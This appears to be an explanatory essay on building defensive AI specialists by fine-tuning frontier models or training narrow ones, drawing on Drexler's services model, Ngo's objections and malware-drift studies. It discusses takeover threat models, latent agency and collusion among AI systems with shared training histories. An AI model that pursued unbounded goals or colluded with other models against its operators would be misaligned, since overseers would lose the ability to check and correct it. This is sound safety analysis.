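# Building defensive AI specialists by fine-tuning frontier models or by training narrow models

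## What a defensive specialist is and why defenders wanted it bounded

A defensive specialist is an AI system built to do one kind of protective work. A typical job is vulnerability triage, the sorting of reported software flaws. Any organisation that publishes software receives these reports from customers, outside researchers and automatic scanners. Somebody has to read each report, decide whether the flaw is real, check for duplicate reports, judge how much harm an intruder could do with the flaw, and send the report to the engineers responsible for the code. Mistakes in triage waste engineers' time on false alarms or leave real flaws unfixed. An AI service could read each report alongside the relevant code and return a verdict, a severity score and a short explanation.

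Builders can make a triage service in two ways. They can further train a general-purpose model, which already handles English and code, on past triage decisions, or they can train a new model from scratch on only flaw reports, code and triage decisions. The two systems might return the same verdict on a routine report, but they differ in what else they can do. Unknown extra abilities are a concern in triage because the system receives reports of unfixed flaws every day.

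### How the two routes work

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. It processes text as tokens, which are fragments about as long as a short word, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the tokens xₜ in the text. The loss would be about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if the model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, and zero if it always gave that token a probability of one.

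Pretraining applies this procedure to a very large and varied collection of text. Developers don't specify which tasks the model should learn, but some knowledge of programming helps it predict the next line of a program. The same is true of arguments, recipes and court judgments, so the weights come to encode a good deal about all of them. The result is a foundation model, which developers can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Some developers let anyone download, run and alter the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the model.

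Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the parent model, on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainers supply worked examples, here flaw reports labeled with the right verdict, and train the model to reduce the same loss as before. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or series of actions, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in general-purpose models increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks.

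Both routes minimise a loss over task data, but they differ in the starting weights θ₀. A narrow model trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from data in its own domain. A fine-tuned specialist starts with its parent's weights, which already encode knowledge of chemistry, French and how people plan and deceive. Fine-tuning on triage changes which of the parent's abilities the model displays. Some may weaken from disuse, but no step of the procedure removes them.

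Two techniques complicate the distinction between fine-tuned and narrow models. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so a small model trained from scratch can acquire some of a large model's knowledge. Unlearning is training or editing meant to remove a particular ability or body of knowledge from a model. Whether fine-tuned or narrow, a model only outputs text or numbers until someone adds a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

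### Drexler's case for services

The wish for bounded defenders is older than today's language models. Eric Drexler set out the idea at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first in talks and then in a book-length report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler (2019) observed in the report that studies of very advanced AI had mostly imagined a single rational agent pursuing goals in the world, like an idealised human decision maker. He proposed looking instead at how developers produce AI systems and what the systems do, which is to provide services. In a talk with the same title, Drexler (2018) described a service as something a person wants, done "in bounded time with bounded resources". His standard example is machine translation, where the task ends once the system has translated the sentence it was given.

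Fear of the single agent rests largely on two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. Drexler accepts the orthogonality thesis and uses it to limit the scope of instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, a highly intelligent system can have a small goal. The intermediate goals help only when the final goal concerns the future. A translation system that has to deliver one sentence gains nothing by acquiring a data centre, and trying would waste resources when its developers judge it on its resource use.

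A small task needs a limit on resources as well as a narrow subject. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that the goal of playing the best possible chess could justify converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. That goal has a narrow subject but no limit on resources. In triage, "find every flaw in this code" likewise has no natural stopping point, while "give a verdict on this report using ten minutes of computing" has one.

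Drexler expects training to produce systems that stay within a bounded task, partly because off-task abilities take up computing and model capacity. Developers who optimise for the task and penalise resource use will therefore remove those abilities, much as designing a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a busload of passengers. He also argues that information absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. This matters a great deal for models trained from scratch. Inference can extend the information a system has, but only so far, since nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language.

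### Bounded systems as a defence

Drexler argues that whether a superintelligent agent whose goals conflict with human ones could take over depends on the capabilities everyone else has when it arrives. Bostrom had listed "superpowers" that such an agent might hold, such as hacking, but he defined them relative to the rest of civilisation, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at any time. Drexler concludes that an agent arriving in a world that already has comparably capable services would have great abilities but no superpower. He expects the services to come first because ordinary research and development can deliver them piece by piece, which would give defenders time to prepare.

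His section on world stability describes how to prepare. Designers run contests in which a red team of very capable systems devises attacks and a blue team devises countermeasures. The designers can give the red team an advantage in the kinds of capabilities it has, and give the blue team as large an advantage in quantity as they like. Defenders then deploy well-resourced security services in advance, monitor physical capabilities that could become threatening, and keep enough resources in reserve to block them.

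None of this requires first solving the problem of giving a superintelligent agent the right values, because the defending services carry out tasks that end. Some of them would still be agents in an ordinary sense. Drexler applies the word to any system best thought of as pursuing goals, making plans and interacting with the world, including self-driving cars. These services differ from the agent they guard against because their goals are bounded.

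Software security is the part of the argument that defenders can act on now. Drexler points to an operating system that already has mathematical proofs of security properties. He calls such guarantees unhackable, which is too strong because a proof covers only the properties it states, under the assumptions it makes. Still, a service that finds and fixes flaws early leaves less for later attackers to exploit, whether they are human or machine, and triage is a modest part of that work.

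The argument holds only if the services arrive first, defenders use their lead, and no single party keeps a decisive advance to itself. Drexler offers it as a brief analysis that raises more questions than it can explore. He also acknowledges the security dilemma, in which one side's nominally defensive systems threaten the other. A model that recognises exploitable flaws can also help attackers. He finds "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services could help somebody build a dangerous agent or make malicious people more effective, and a set of linked services might begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

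Drexler also argues that AI systems are unlikely to collude against their operators if they differ in history, knowledge and role, and he lists shared histories among the conditions that make collusion easier. This bears directly on the choice between the two routes, because specialists fine-tuned from the same parent share most of their history. If one of them writes a patch and another checks it, the check is probably weaker than their separate roles suggest.

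### Four kinds of limit

"Bounded" covers several kinds of limit in Drexler's account. For convenience, they can be divided into limits on what a system knows, what it can do, what resources it can use and what it aims at. In a working system these limits affect one another. A cap on resources also cuts short any long plan, and a model that knows nothing about networks will do little with access to one.

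| Limit | In the triage service | From-scratch narrow model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts and skills held in the weights | The choice of training data sets the limit | The parent's knowledge comes along; the defender has to remove it or contain it |
| Action | The files, tools and networks within reach | The operator sets the limit in the harness | The operator sets the limit in the harness |
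| Resources | Time, computing and money per report | The operator sets the limit; a small model usually costs less to run | The operator sets the limit |
| Aims | What the system's behaviour tends toward | No guarantee, though narrow data offer little from which to learn long-range goals | No guarantee, and the parent may bring tendencies of its own |

Of the limits in the table, only the from-scratch model's limited knowledge is built in by construction. This limit holds even if the operator later makes a mistake with permissions. A fine-tuned model has no such limit, so its defender must bound it through further training, unlearning or controls around the model, each of which can fail in a way that missing knowledge cannot.

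The limits on a specialist's actions and resources depend on the system around it, whether it was fine-tuned from a frontier model or trained from scratch. A triage service that can only return a verdict and a score tightly limits what the model can do. A harness that gives the model a command line and an internet connection removes most of that limit. The relevant boundary is what security workers call scope, the systems and actions that a defender has authorised for the task.

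Aims are the hardest property to bound, because nobody can confidently infer them from a model's weights. The worry is that a fine-tuned specialist may have latent agency, a capacity or tendency to pursue goals over many steps that its task does not require. Triage requires reading and judging, but a parent model that can also run a week-long software project does not lose that ability just because it is fine-tuned to fill in a severity field. A model trained from scratch to map reports to verdicts can be presumed to lack this ability, since it has had little chance to acquire it. But it could learn to pursue goals over many steps within its domain if its builders trained it by reinforcement learning on long chains of action.

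Training a model from scratch also limits its knowledge less than it might seem. Flaw reports often describe flaws in enough detail for an engineer to reproduce them, so a triage model trained only on these reports still learns things that would be useful to an attacker. It doesn't learn how to write a persuasive email, how an organisation pays its invoices, or what a monitoring system detects, which limits what it could do outside its job. These gaps also explain much of why such a model reasons less well, since the difficult reports are the ones that depend on something outside the training data.

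Drexler thought a safe service could know a great deal about the world and still keep to a bounded task. He saw limiting knowledge as one of several ways to bound a system. A defender who agrees will rely on the other three limits, which neither fine-tuning a frontier model nor training a narrow one supplies.

### What language models changed

The 2019 report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Drexler returned to it in 2023, when the much stronger GPT-4 was in use, and judged that his abstract picture still fitted the world well, though the technology was far from anything he had anticipated. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Language models showed that a single general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. On this view, generality makes specialisation easier, because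 developers can specialise a general model through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or prompts.

For defenders, this is a significant amendment to the argument that cost would push developers to remove abilities a task did not need. The developer of a foundation model pays for general abilities once, in pretraining, and every later specialist gets them almost free. The pressure toward smaller and cheaper models still exists, as Drexler noted, but it no longer guarantees that a translation system cannot also plan. He described the task focus produced by fine-tuning and prompting as flawed but bounded.

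He was less reassuring about goals. He took language models as evidence that intelligence can emerge without goals of its own. But he also observed that prompts can readily make the same models play the part of an AI system that pursues goals, including very bad ones, and that general agentic systems now looked easier to build than he had thought. This comes close to describing latent agency, even though he had the most reason to play it down.

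In his review, Drexler skipped sections 26 to 37, including those on security services and world stability, as outside its focus or too broad and forward-looking to summarise. The defensive argument therefore remains as he wrote it in 2019, with purpose-built components in mind. His general position has not changed. In a later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he maintains that people can steer superintelligent-level capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that follow their own agendas.

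### Ngo's objections

The most useful doubts about the model come from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed it with Drexler several times while the report was in preparation. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argues that a powerful service is hard to make safe on its own, while weak services are hard to combine into something that competes with a unified agent.

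Much of Ngo's argument concerns the second half. He argued that many complex tasks do not split cleanly. His example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He could not see how separate services would share that work. Even where tasks do split, people use the same mental faculties for most of them, so developers would find it more efficient to build one system with those faculties than many systems that each learn them again. Requiring humans to specify the parts, or even to understand how they fit together, would reduce performance, because training a whole system end to end already tended to work better than designing its structure by hand.

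Events since then favour Ngo on how developers build models. A foundation model is a single system whose capabilities serve thousands of tasks, and Drexler concedes in his 2023 review that language models show how one system can have broad functionality. Events favour Drexler on how people use the models, at least for work like triage, where each report is judged independently. A defender who wants one such service doesn't need to answer Ngo's point about decomposition, because the service only has to be competitive at triage.

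The point applies again when the defender joins services together. Triage feeds patching, patching feeds testing, and something has to decide what to do first when forty reports arrive during an attack. Ngo argued that a service directing other services would need broad knowledge of the world, strong planning and very long episodes to carry out and monitor its plans. Boundedness was supposed to exclude those features. He guessed that Drexler would answer by building the overseer out of bounded services, in which case they disagree about how competitive such an overseer would be. The 2019 report leans towards that approach, and has people make the high-level choices from options the services supply. Whether people can do this fast enough is an empirical question, and the answer may be different during an attack than in a quiet week. Ngo also expected commercial pressure to remove people from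 these decisions, and he reports that Drexler accepts this is a danger.

Ngo's other objection is to the defensive argument itself. He wrote that somebody will eventually have the technology to build a unified agent that pursues an unbounded goal, and that such agents will overtake systems of services because they have a more efficient internal structure and work harder at improving themselves. Drexler's reply is in effect the stability argument, that by then the defenders will have had years to prepare and can put far greater resources into the field. This answers Ngo only if greater resources can make up for worse reasoning, which Drexler asserts more than he shows. More computing and an earlier start might make up for a small, constant gap in reasoning between attacker and defender, but probably not for a growing one.

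Ngo also agreed with much of the model. He thought services would probably replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman system existed, and that superintelligent services were significantly less likely than unified agents to cause an existential catastrophe. He valued the model most as a research agenda for studying systems made of modular, bounded parts and finding out in what ways they are safer.

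His dilemma applies almost unchanged to the two routes. The triage model trained from scratch is the weak service, which is easy to trust but perhaps too shallow for the reports that matter. The model fine-tuned from a frontier parent is more powerful, but its limits are only as good as the work used to impose them. Can a defender keep enough of the parent's reasoning to be useful against a capable attacker and still have grounds for believing the system will stay within the task?

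## Deciding how much general ability a defensive task needs

Some defensive tasks need very little of a frontier model's reasoning ability. For these, a builder can train a narrow model and avoid the work of containing the other abilities that a fine-tuned model would inherit from the frontier model. To identify such tasks, the builder can ask whether the output is fixed, whether labelled data are plentiful, whether an adversary keeps changing the problem, and whether success depends on knowledge from outside the domain.

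An output is fixed if the builder can list the possible answers, or at least their form, in advance, as with a label of "malicious" or "harmless". An account of how an intruder got into a company's network is not fixed. A narrow model trained from scratch learns nearly everything from labelled data, which are past inputs paired with the right answers. These examples become less useful when an adversary changes the problem. A lack of outside knowledge is the hardest of these problems to fix, because collecting more of the domain's own data doesn't supply that knowledge.

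If the only difficulty is that the problem keeps changing, a builder can keep a narrow model and retrain it regularly on newly labeled data. If the task also depends on outside knowledge, more data from the domain won't help much, and fine-tuning a general model is usually the practical choice. Open-ended output mostly affects safety, because a system that may write or do almost anything is harder for the operator to check.

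The table applies the test to three defensive tasks. It also includes protein-structure prediction, which suits narrow training unusually well.

| Task | Fixed output? | Plentiful labels? | Changing adversary? | Outside knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure prediction | Yes, the positions of atoms | Yes | No | Little |
| Malware classification | Yes, a label | Yes, but they age | Yes | Little for familiar malware, more for new kinds |
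| Vulnerability discovery | No, though running the program can confirm many findings | Only for flaws already found | Partly, as code and attack methods change | A good deal |
| Incident investigation | No | Few | Yes, and the intruder may hide evidence | A great deal |

### Where narrow training works and where it decays

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A structure predictor takes the chain's sequence and returns the positions of its atoms. Laboratories have spent decades measuring structures and depositing them in a public archive, so a builder has plenty of correct answers to train on. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned the task from protein data and didn't need general text. No adversary changes how proteins fold to defeat the predictor, so what it learned last year is still true.

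Malware classification has almost the same form. The classifier receives a file and returns a label, and security companies hold large collections of labelled files. But malware authors have an incentive to write programs that look unlike earlier ones, and harmless software changes too. The relation between files and their correct labels therefore changes over time, which researchers call concept drift, and a classifier gets steadily worse if its weights aren't updated.

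For years, much of this decay did not show up in published results. Researchers had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99 for Android malware detectors. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious programs that the detector flags. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that such scores were commonly inflated. Some experiments split the samples without regard to date, so a detector could train on programs newer than the ones in its test. Others used an unrealistic mix of malicious and harmless programs, which can greatly change precision. If a detector catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless programs, its precision is about 99% when half the programs are malicious, but about 49% when only one in a hundred is. Pendlebury and colleagues set out rules for avoiding both errors and used them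 to re-examine three published classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

Newer studies with time-ordered tests show how fast the decay can be. *Moirae* (2026) trained existing Android detectors on samples from 2011 to 2016 and tested them on samples from the next five years. The accuracy of one detector, CL-Malware, fell from 92.5% in 2017 to 61.5% in 2021. New malware families can't be the whole explanation. *AndroTruth* (2025) tested two classifiers on naming a sample's family, using only families that also appeared in training, and both still did much worse on later samples than on a random split.

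The decline can also be small. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a feature-based classifier called EMBER dropped from an F1 of 0.948 on samples from summer 2023 to 0.905 on samples from the second half of 2024. These studies use different data and measures, so a builder can't infer a general rate of decline from them and has to measure it on the files the system will receive.

Retraining helps, but it doesn't restore the original performance. In *REPLICANT* (2026), unadapted classifiers had a time-averaged F1 of 26.7 out of 100 over three years of drift. Active learning, which picks informative new samples for people to label and then retrains on them, raised the figure to 49.8. An extended version of the earlier framework, *TESSERACT* (2024), also reports that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining.

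Broader systems may age better, but the evidence here comes from researchers testing systems they built themselves. *Moirae* uses a group of AI agents, without any fine-tuning, to watch a program run and judge its behaviour. Their accuracy stayed between roughly 87% and 92% in all five years. *AsmRAG* has a language model compare a program's code with similar code from known samples, and its F1 fell by only 1.7 points. The *Moirae* comparison is also weaker because a language model in use in 2026 has probably read about malware from 2021, while the older detectors had seen nothing after 2016. The agents also missed more malware over time. Their recall fell to about 77% in 2021, since some malicious behaviour only appears under conditions that a test run may not produce. CL-Malware was at least as accurate as the agents in 2017, when its training data were fairly recent.

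Malware classification is therefore still a good candidate for a narrow model, provided the builder plans for continual labelling and retraining. The builder can also monitor drift. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, trained simple rule-based classifiers on successive periods and compared the rules. When they used two-month periods and compared how much weight each feature carried, their measure of drift rose with the loss of accuracy for every pair of malware families they tested. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage with Semantic Consistency* (2026) describes two other safeguards, Transcend and Transcendent, which withhold low-confidence predictions under drift. A defender could send the files left unclassified to an analyst or a broader model, so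 that only a small part of the work needs general ability.

### Why breadth can help inside a narrow task

Breadth may matter even when the problem doesn't change, because some skills are very hard to learn without simpler ones. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) demonstrate this most clearly in *On the creation of narrow AI*, using an artificial task in which they controlled exactly how skills depend on one another.

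The task uses parity, which is whether a set of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Each input had 64 task bits and four control bits, and each control bit was tied to its own four positions among the 64. When one control bit was on, the network had to report the parity of its four positions. Michaud and colleagues call this an atomic task. When all four control bits were on, the network had to report the parity of all sixteen positions together, which is a composite task. Since the four sets don't overlap, the composite answer is

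y = p₁ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ p₃ ⊕ p₄,

where pᵢ is the answer to the i-th atomic task and ⊕ means "odd if exactly one of the two is odd". A network that can already do the atomic tasks only has to combine four bits.

A network trained only on composite examples has a far harder problem. Knowing fifteen of the sixteen bits gives no information about their parity. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen. The difficulty of learning a parity grows exponentially with its length, even though training doesn't search through the combinations one by one.

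Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four atomic tasks and the composite one. Within two billion samples, 27 of them learned the composite task, typically needing no more than 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained on the composite task alone with the same limit. None learned it, although they were trained on at least as many composite examples as the first group. When the networks had one hidden layer instead of two, only 19 of 40 learned the composite task from the mixture, and they learned it much more slowly. Widening the single layer to give the network about as many weights as the two-layer version did not help. Michaud and colleagues suggest that in the two-layer networks, the first layer computes the four short parities and the second combines them.

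Judging whether code contains a flaw requires following what the program does, knowing what its author intended and noticing where the two differ. A model trained only on code labelled "flawed" or "sound" has to learn all three skills from those labels, much like the networks trained only on composite examples.

The extra data that helped in this experiment taught the component skills of the target task. Michaud and colleagues did not show that unrelated skills help, so the result does not establish that general models are better. A builder who knew which simpler skills a task depends on could train on those and leave out the rest. In a real domain nobody has the complete list, and one attraction of a foundation model is that its training probably covered most of those skills by accident. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show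 effects this strong. They also point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a large body of general text.

### What pruning a broad network achieved

If a network needs breadth mainly during learning, a builder might train a broad one and then prune it by deleting parts, such as individual neurons. Michaud and colleagues found that skills usually share neurons, which complicates pruning.

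They trained small networks on two separate groups of parity tasks and tried to keep the composite task of one group while deleting the other. In some networks this worked. In others, a short period of further training partly restored the skill they had tried to remove, and the outcome depended heavily on the random numbers with which training had begun. They got better results by first training the network on the wanted task with an added penalty,

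R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²),

where each group g holds the weights attached to one neuron. The penalty pushes whole neurons toward zero unless the wanted task needs them. In the network they show, this allowed heavier pruning, and the unwanted skill did not return at any level of pruning.

The same paper compares pruning with other ways of making a small model. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the narrow task was to classify only the even digits, and each method had to reach 97% accuracy. Both pruning methods needed less data for a given size than distillation or training from scratch, and only aggressive pruning could consistently get below 25 hidden neurons. For language models, the task was predicting Python code. The researchers pruned Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, an open-weight model with about a billion weights, then trained the pruned model further on Python. For a given size and amount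 of Python data, this did substantially better than training a new model or distilling one from the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

That result applies to a defender who already has a general model to cut down, because the comparison counts the data used to make the narrow model but not the far larger amount used to train its parent. The comparison also measures only how well the pruned models predict Python. Michaud and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test what else the models could still do. A good deal may remain, since after enough retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least useful for Python. This suggests that there was no separate "Python part" to keep. Until someone tests what else a pruned model can do, it should be treated like a fine-tuned one and presumed to retain its parent's abilities. Other ways of removing abilities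 need the same kind of test.

The experiments by Michaud and colleagues bear on a disagreement about what general ability consists of, but they don't settle it. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, a builder should in principle be able to extract the ones a task needs and get a strong specialist. If intelligence instead comes from a single unified algorithm, which they also consider, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be very hard to make.

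### Vulnerability discovery and the origin of Mythos Preview's skill

The strongest case for using general models in defence comes from finding unknown flaws in software. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose frontier model, and gave selected organisations access to it for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Finding that flaw evidently required working out what was wrong with the line rather than just running it.

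Anthropic describes its Mythos model's security skill as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". Agentic coding means writing and running software over many steps with little supervision. Logan Graham, who leads the company's frontier red team, similarly called the model "extremely autonomous" in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) and said its reasoning gave it the skills of an advanced security researcher.

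Anthropic's statement that the model's security skill came with general progress is some evidence, because the company knows what went into the training and outsiders do not. It also has little to gain from admitting that ordinary progress brought a dangerous ability, though it sells general models and benefits when customers believe in them. The other evidence is high scores on coding tests, which show that the model has both coding skill and security skill but not whether one produced the other. A proper test would compare two versions of the model, one of them trained without any security material. The announcement describes no such experiment. Even "general" training on code includes many bug reports and security fixes, so the skill could owe much to security data although nobody set out to teach it.

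Independent testers can confirm that Mythos Preview is skilled at cyberattacks, but not where that skill came from. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in controlled evaluations that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when told to, and called it a step up over earlier frontier models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in exploit development, the work of turning a known flaw into unauthorised behaviour. Both findings would be just as likely if Anthropic had trained the model heavily on security.

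The statement suggests that a general model can reach this level in vulnerability discovery, but it doesn't show that a narrower model couldn't. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) adds two practical doubts. First, Anthropic reported that the model's severity ratings agreed with those of security contractors 89% of the time, but did not report the false alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output. Similar models that detect nearly every real bug also report plausible flaws in code that has already been corrected. Second, language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as widely used open-source software. An organisation with unusual private code should therefore test a candidate model on that code, including versions in which the flaws have been fixed.

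If Anthropic's explanation is right, models find flaws by working through a large program over many steps, trying things and revising a plan. The ability to do this would be the same one that defenders worry about under the name of latent agency. A builder who removed it to keep a model bounded could not expect the model to stay as good at finding flaws.

### Incident investigation

After an incident, an investigator has to reconstruct what happened from logs, messages and account records. Suppose an employee's account logs in from another country at three in the morning and downloads the payroll files. That could be an intruder, or an accountant on a business trip before payday. To decide, the investigator needs to know about travel, time zones and how the company pays people, none of which appears in a dataset of attacks. Labelled examples are also scarce, because organisations seldom publish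 the full records of a break-in and networks differ.

Narrow models can do parts of the job, such as labeling the malware found on a machine or flagging logins that differ from an employee's usual pattern. But someone still has to combine their findings and revise the explanation as each one arrives. Ngo thought this kind of work would not divide neatly among services, and it is the strongest case of the three for a general parent.

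Even then, the knowledge in a model's weights won't be enough. In *The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity*, Garg (2025) draws on experience of running language models in security products. He finds them useful because they can reason across scattered sources, such as several organisations' differing assessments of one vulnerability, but argues that security knowledge changes faster than a fixed model can follow. A builder can keep up by training the model further or by using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Past a certain point, though, extra documents distract the model and lower its accuracy. Garg recommends human review wherever precision can't be assured.

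Retrieval has an advantage for boundedness that Garg does not discuss. The operator can see which documents the model received and withdraw them, which isn't possible with knowledge stored in the weights. Retrieval supplies facts, but the model must already be able to reason about them.

His account also applies to vulnerability triage. A company may face thousands of known vulnerabilities, of which only a handful are immediately exploitable or relevant to its operations. The answer has a fixed format, but the right answer depends on how the company's systems fit together and which updates would break them. A triage service may therefore need a knowledgeable model even though its output is short.

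### Broad knowledge inside a bounded task

Drexler uses machine translation to argue that a bounded service can have broad knowledge. To translate any text well, a system would have to understand sports, chemistry, cultural references and human motives, so developers have good reason to give it as much knowledge of the world as they can. But the system is still a function that takes one string of text and returns another. Drexler argues that training focused on translation keeps it to that task. Nobody needs to define the task formally, because the training examples, the objective and the resource limits already determine what the system does.

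He also doubts that builders would divide knowledge between modules in ways that help safety. A module for translating chemistry textbooks would benefit from what another module had learned about mathematics, so builders would let expertise overlap wherever that improved performance. This fits the parity experiment quite well, where networks learned the composite task only with the help of related tasks.

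Drexler leaves open how many tasks resemble translation. He expects broad knowledge to be harmless in itself when used for work such as driving cars or planning a city's transport, but he warns that the risks would be enormous if autonomous corporations used similar understanding to maximise profit without constraint.

Malware classification and triage are the security tasks closest to translation, because the model only has to return a label or a verdict. Vulnerability discovery is less like translation. A builder could restrict the model to reading code and writing a report, but it could then no longer run the program to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Restricting the model to text doesn't always prevent harm either, because somebody may install a patch it proposes.

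Incident investigation could be a bounded task or an open-ended one. If people hand the model a set of records and it returns an explanation, the task is still bounded, much like translation. An investigator that can query any system in the company will probably solve more cases, but how bounded it is will depend on what those queries can reach.

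## Choosing the model to start from

A builder who knows how much general ability a task needs still has to choose the weights to start from. The builder can train a narrow model from random weights, adapt a small open-weight model, or use a frontier model. Using a frontier model usually means depending on its developer. If the developer keeps the weights private, the builder can only prompt the model or use a version the developer has tuned.

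Published comparisons of these options are easy to misread. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores fifteen points higher than a frontier model. Fine-tuning may have produced the whole gap, or the parent may already have been ahead. The gap splits into two parts:

specialist − frontier = (specialist − parent) + (parent − frontier).

Only the specialist's gain over its untuned parent measures what fine-tuning added, so a study that leaves out the parent can't show whether the fine-tuning was worth doing. Scores also depend on the harness, since models do better with suitable tools or more attempts. Most of the security evidence comes from people who built or sell one of the systems they tested.

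### Training from scratch

Training from scratch remains a sensible choice for malware classification, and it is the only option that inherently limits what the model knows. But none of the recent security language models compared here were trained from random weights on security data alone, although some developers' wording suggests that theirs were.

Microsoft's security model is a fine-tuned general model, since the line of models it comes from was trained on data that included Wikipedia, books and a large crawl of the web. Microsoft trained the whole line itself, and Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, describe it as "built from scratch, in-house". Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, argue for "vertical" foundation models, specialised for one industry, but they built both of their own security models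 from an existing open model with 80 billion weights.

Dahiya and colleagues cite StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder in programming and BloombergGPT in finance, among others, as specialised models that beat larger general ones. These comparisons apply only to the general models of their time. The specialist's developer has to pay for each new version, while a new general model can bring improvements in many fields at once. A builder therefore has to check whether a specialist still outperforms the general models available when making the choice.

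### A small model for a fixed set of labels

Document screening suits a small adapted model. An organisation may want to check files for passwords, medical records or malicious code without sending them to an outside company. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) describes a system that does this on the organisation's own computers. Dobrovolskyi fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, to sort documents into seven categories and 51 subcategories. A compressed version runs on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. The training set held 78,358 examples, which is enough to teach an existing language model a labelling scheme but far too few to train one from scratch.

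His main test used 1,000 synthetic documents. A second test used 500 documents from public collections, 100 of them medical transcriptions. The table shows the share of documents that each model put in the right category.

| Model | Synthetic documents | Public documents | Medical transcriptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B | 95.0% | 93.8% | 82% |
| Untuned Qwen 3.5 27B | 86.3% | 86.6% | 100% |
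| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 82.0% | 100% |

On the synthetic test, the fine-tuned model beat the commercial models by 15 to 20 points. The untuned parent already led the two Claude models by 6.4 points, and fine-tuning added 8.7, for a total lead of 15.1. A model with 27 billion weights is unlikely to be more capable in general than GPT-5, so the scores probably reflect something other than general capability, such as agreement with Dobrovolskyi's labelling conventions. Much of the commercial models' deficit came from flagging harmless documents, but all four were slightly better than the fine-tuned model at recognising malicious content and credentials.

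The subcategory results also suggest that conventions mattered. Fine-tuning raised subcategory accuracy from 19.0% to 48.2%. GPT-5 scored 11.6%, partly because it used names that were not in the scheme. Dobrovolskyi concludes that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to keep to the scheme, since the parent already distinguished the main categories well. The specialist was also trained throughout on the test's instructions, and he did not adjust the prompt for the other models. The commercial models he tested dated from 2025, although he used the newer Claude Opus 4.6 to help write the software.

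The public documents are weaker evidence for fine-tuning than they seem, because five of the six collections have counterparts in the training data. The specialist led the best commercial model by 7.4 points overall, and fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of that lead, since the specialist's parent was almost level with the commercial model. On the 400 documents from the five collections, the specialist scored about 97%, against 83% for Claude Sonnet 4. Dobrovolskyi explicitly excluded the sixth collection, medical transcriptions, from training, and on those the specialist did worse than its parent.

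A defender could therefore expect a large gain on documents that resemble the training examples and perhaps a loss on unfamiliar ones. The loss was fairly mild here, because the specialist labeled the 18 transcriptions it got wrong as personal information rather than safe.

Dobrovolskyi chose a small model but still relied on GPT-4, which wrote about 59% of the training examples. The specialist therefore learned partly from the outputs of a former frontier model, much as in distillation. A defender looking only for leaked passwords might not need a language model. A set of 48 hand-written text patterns correctly classified 84% of the documents containing credentials in a fraction of a millisecond, though it recognised none of the medical or confidential ones.

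### Whether the gain comes from the weights or the method

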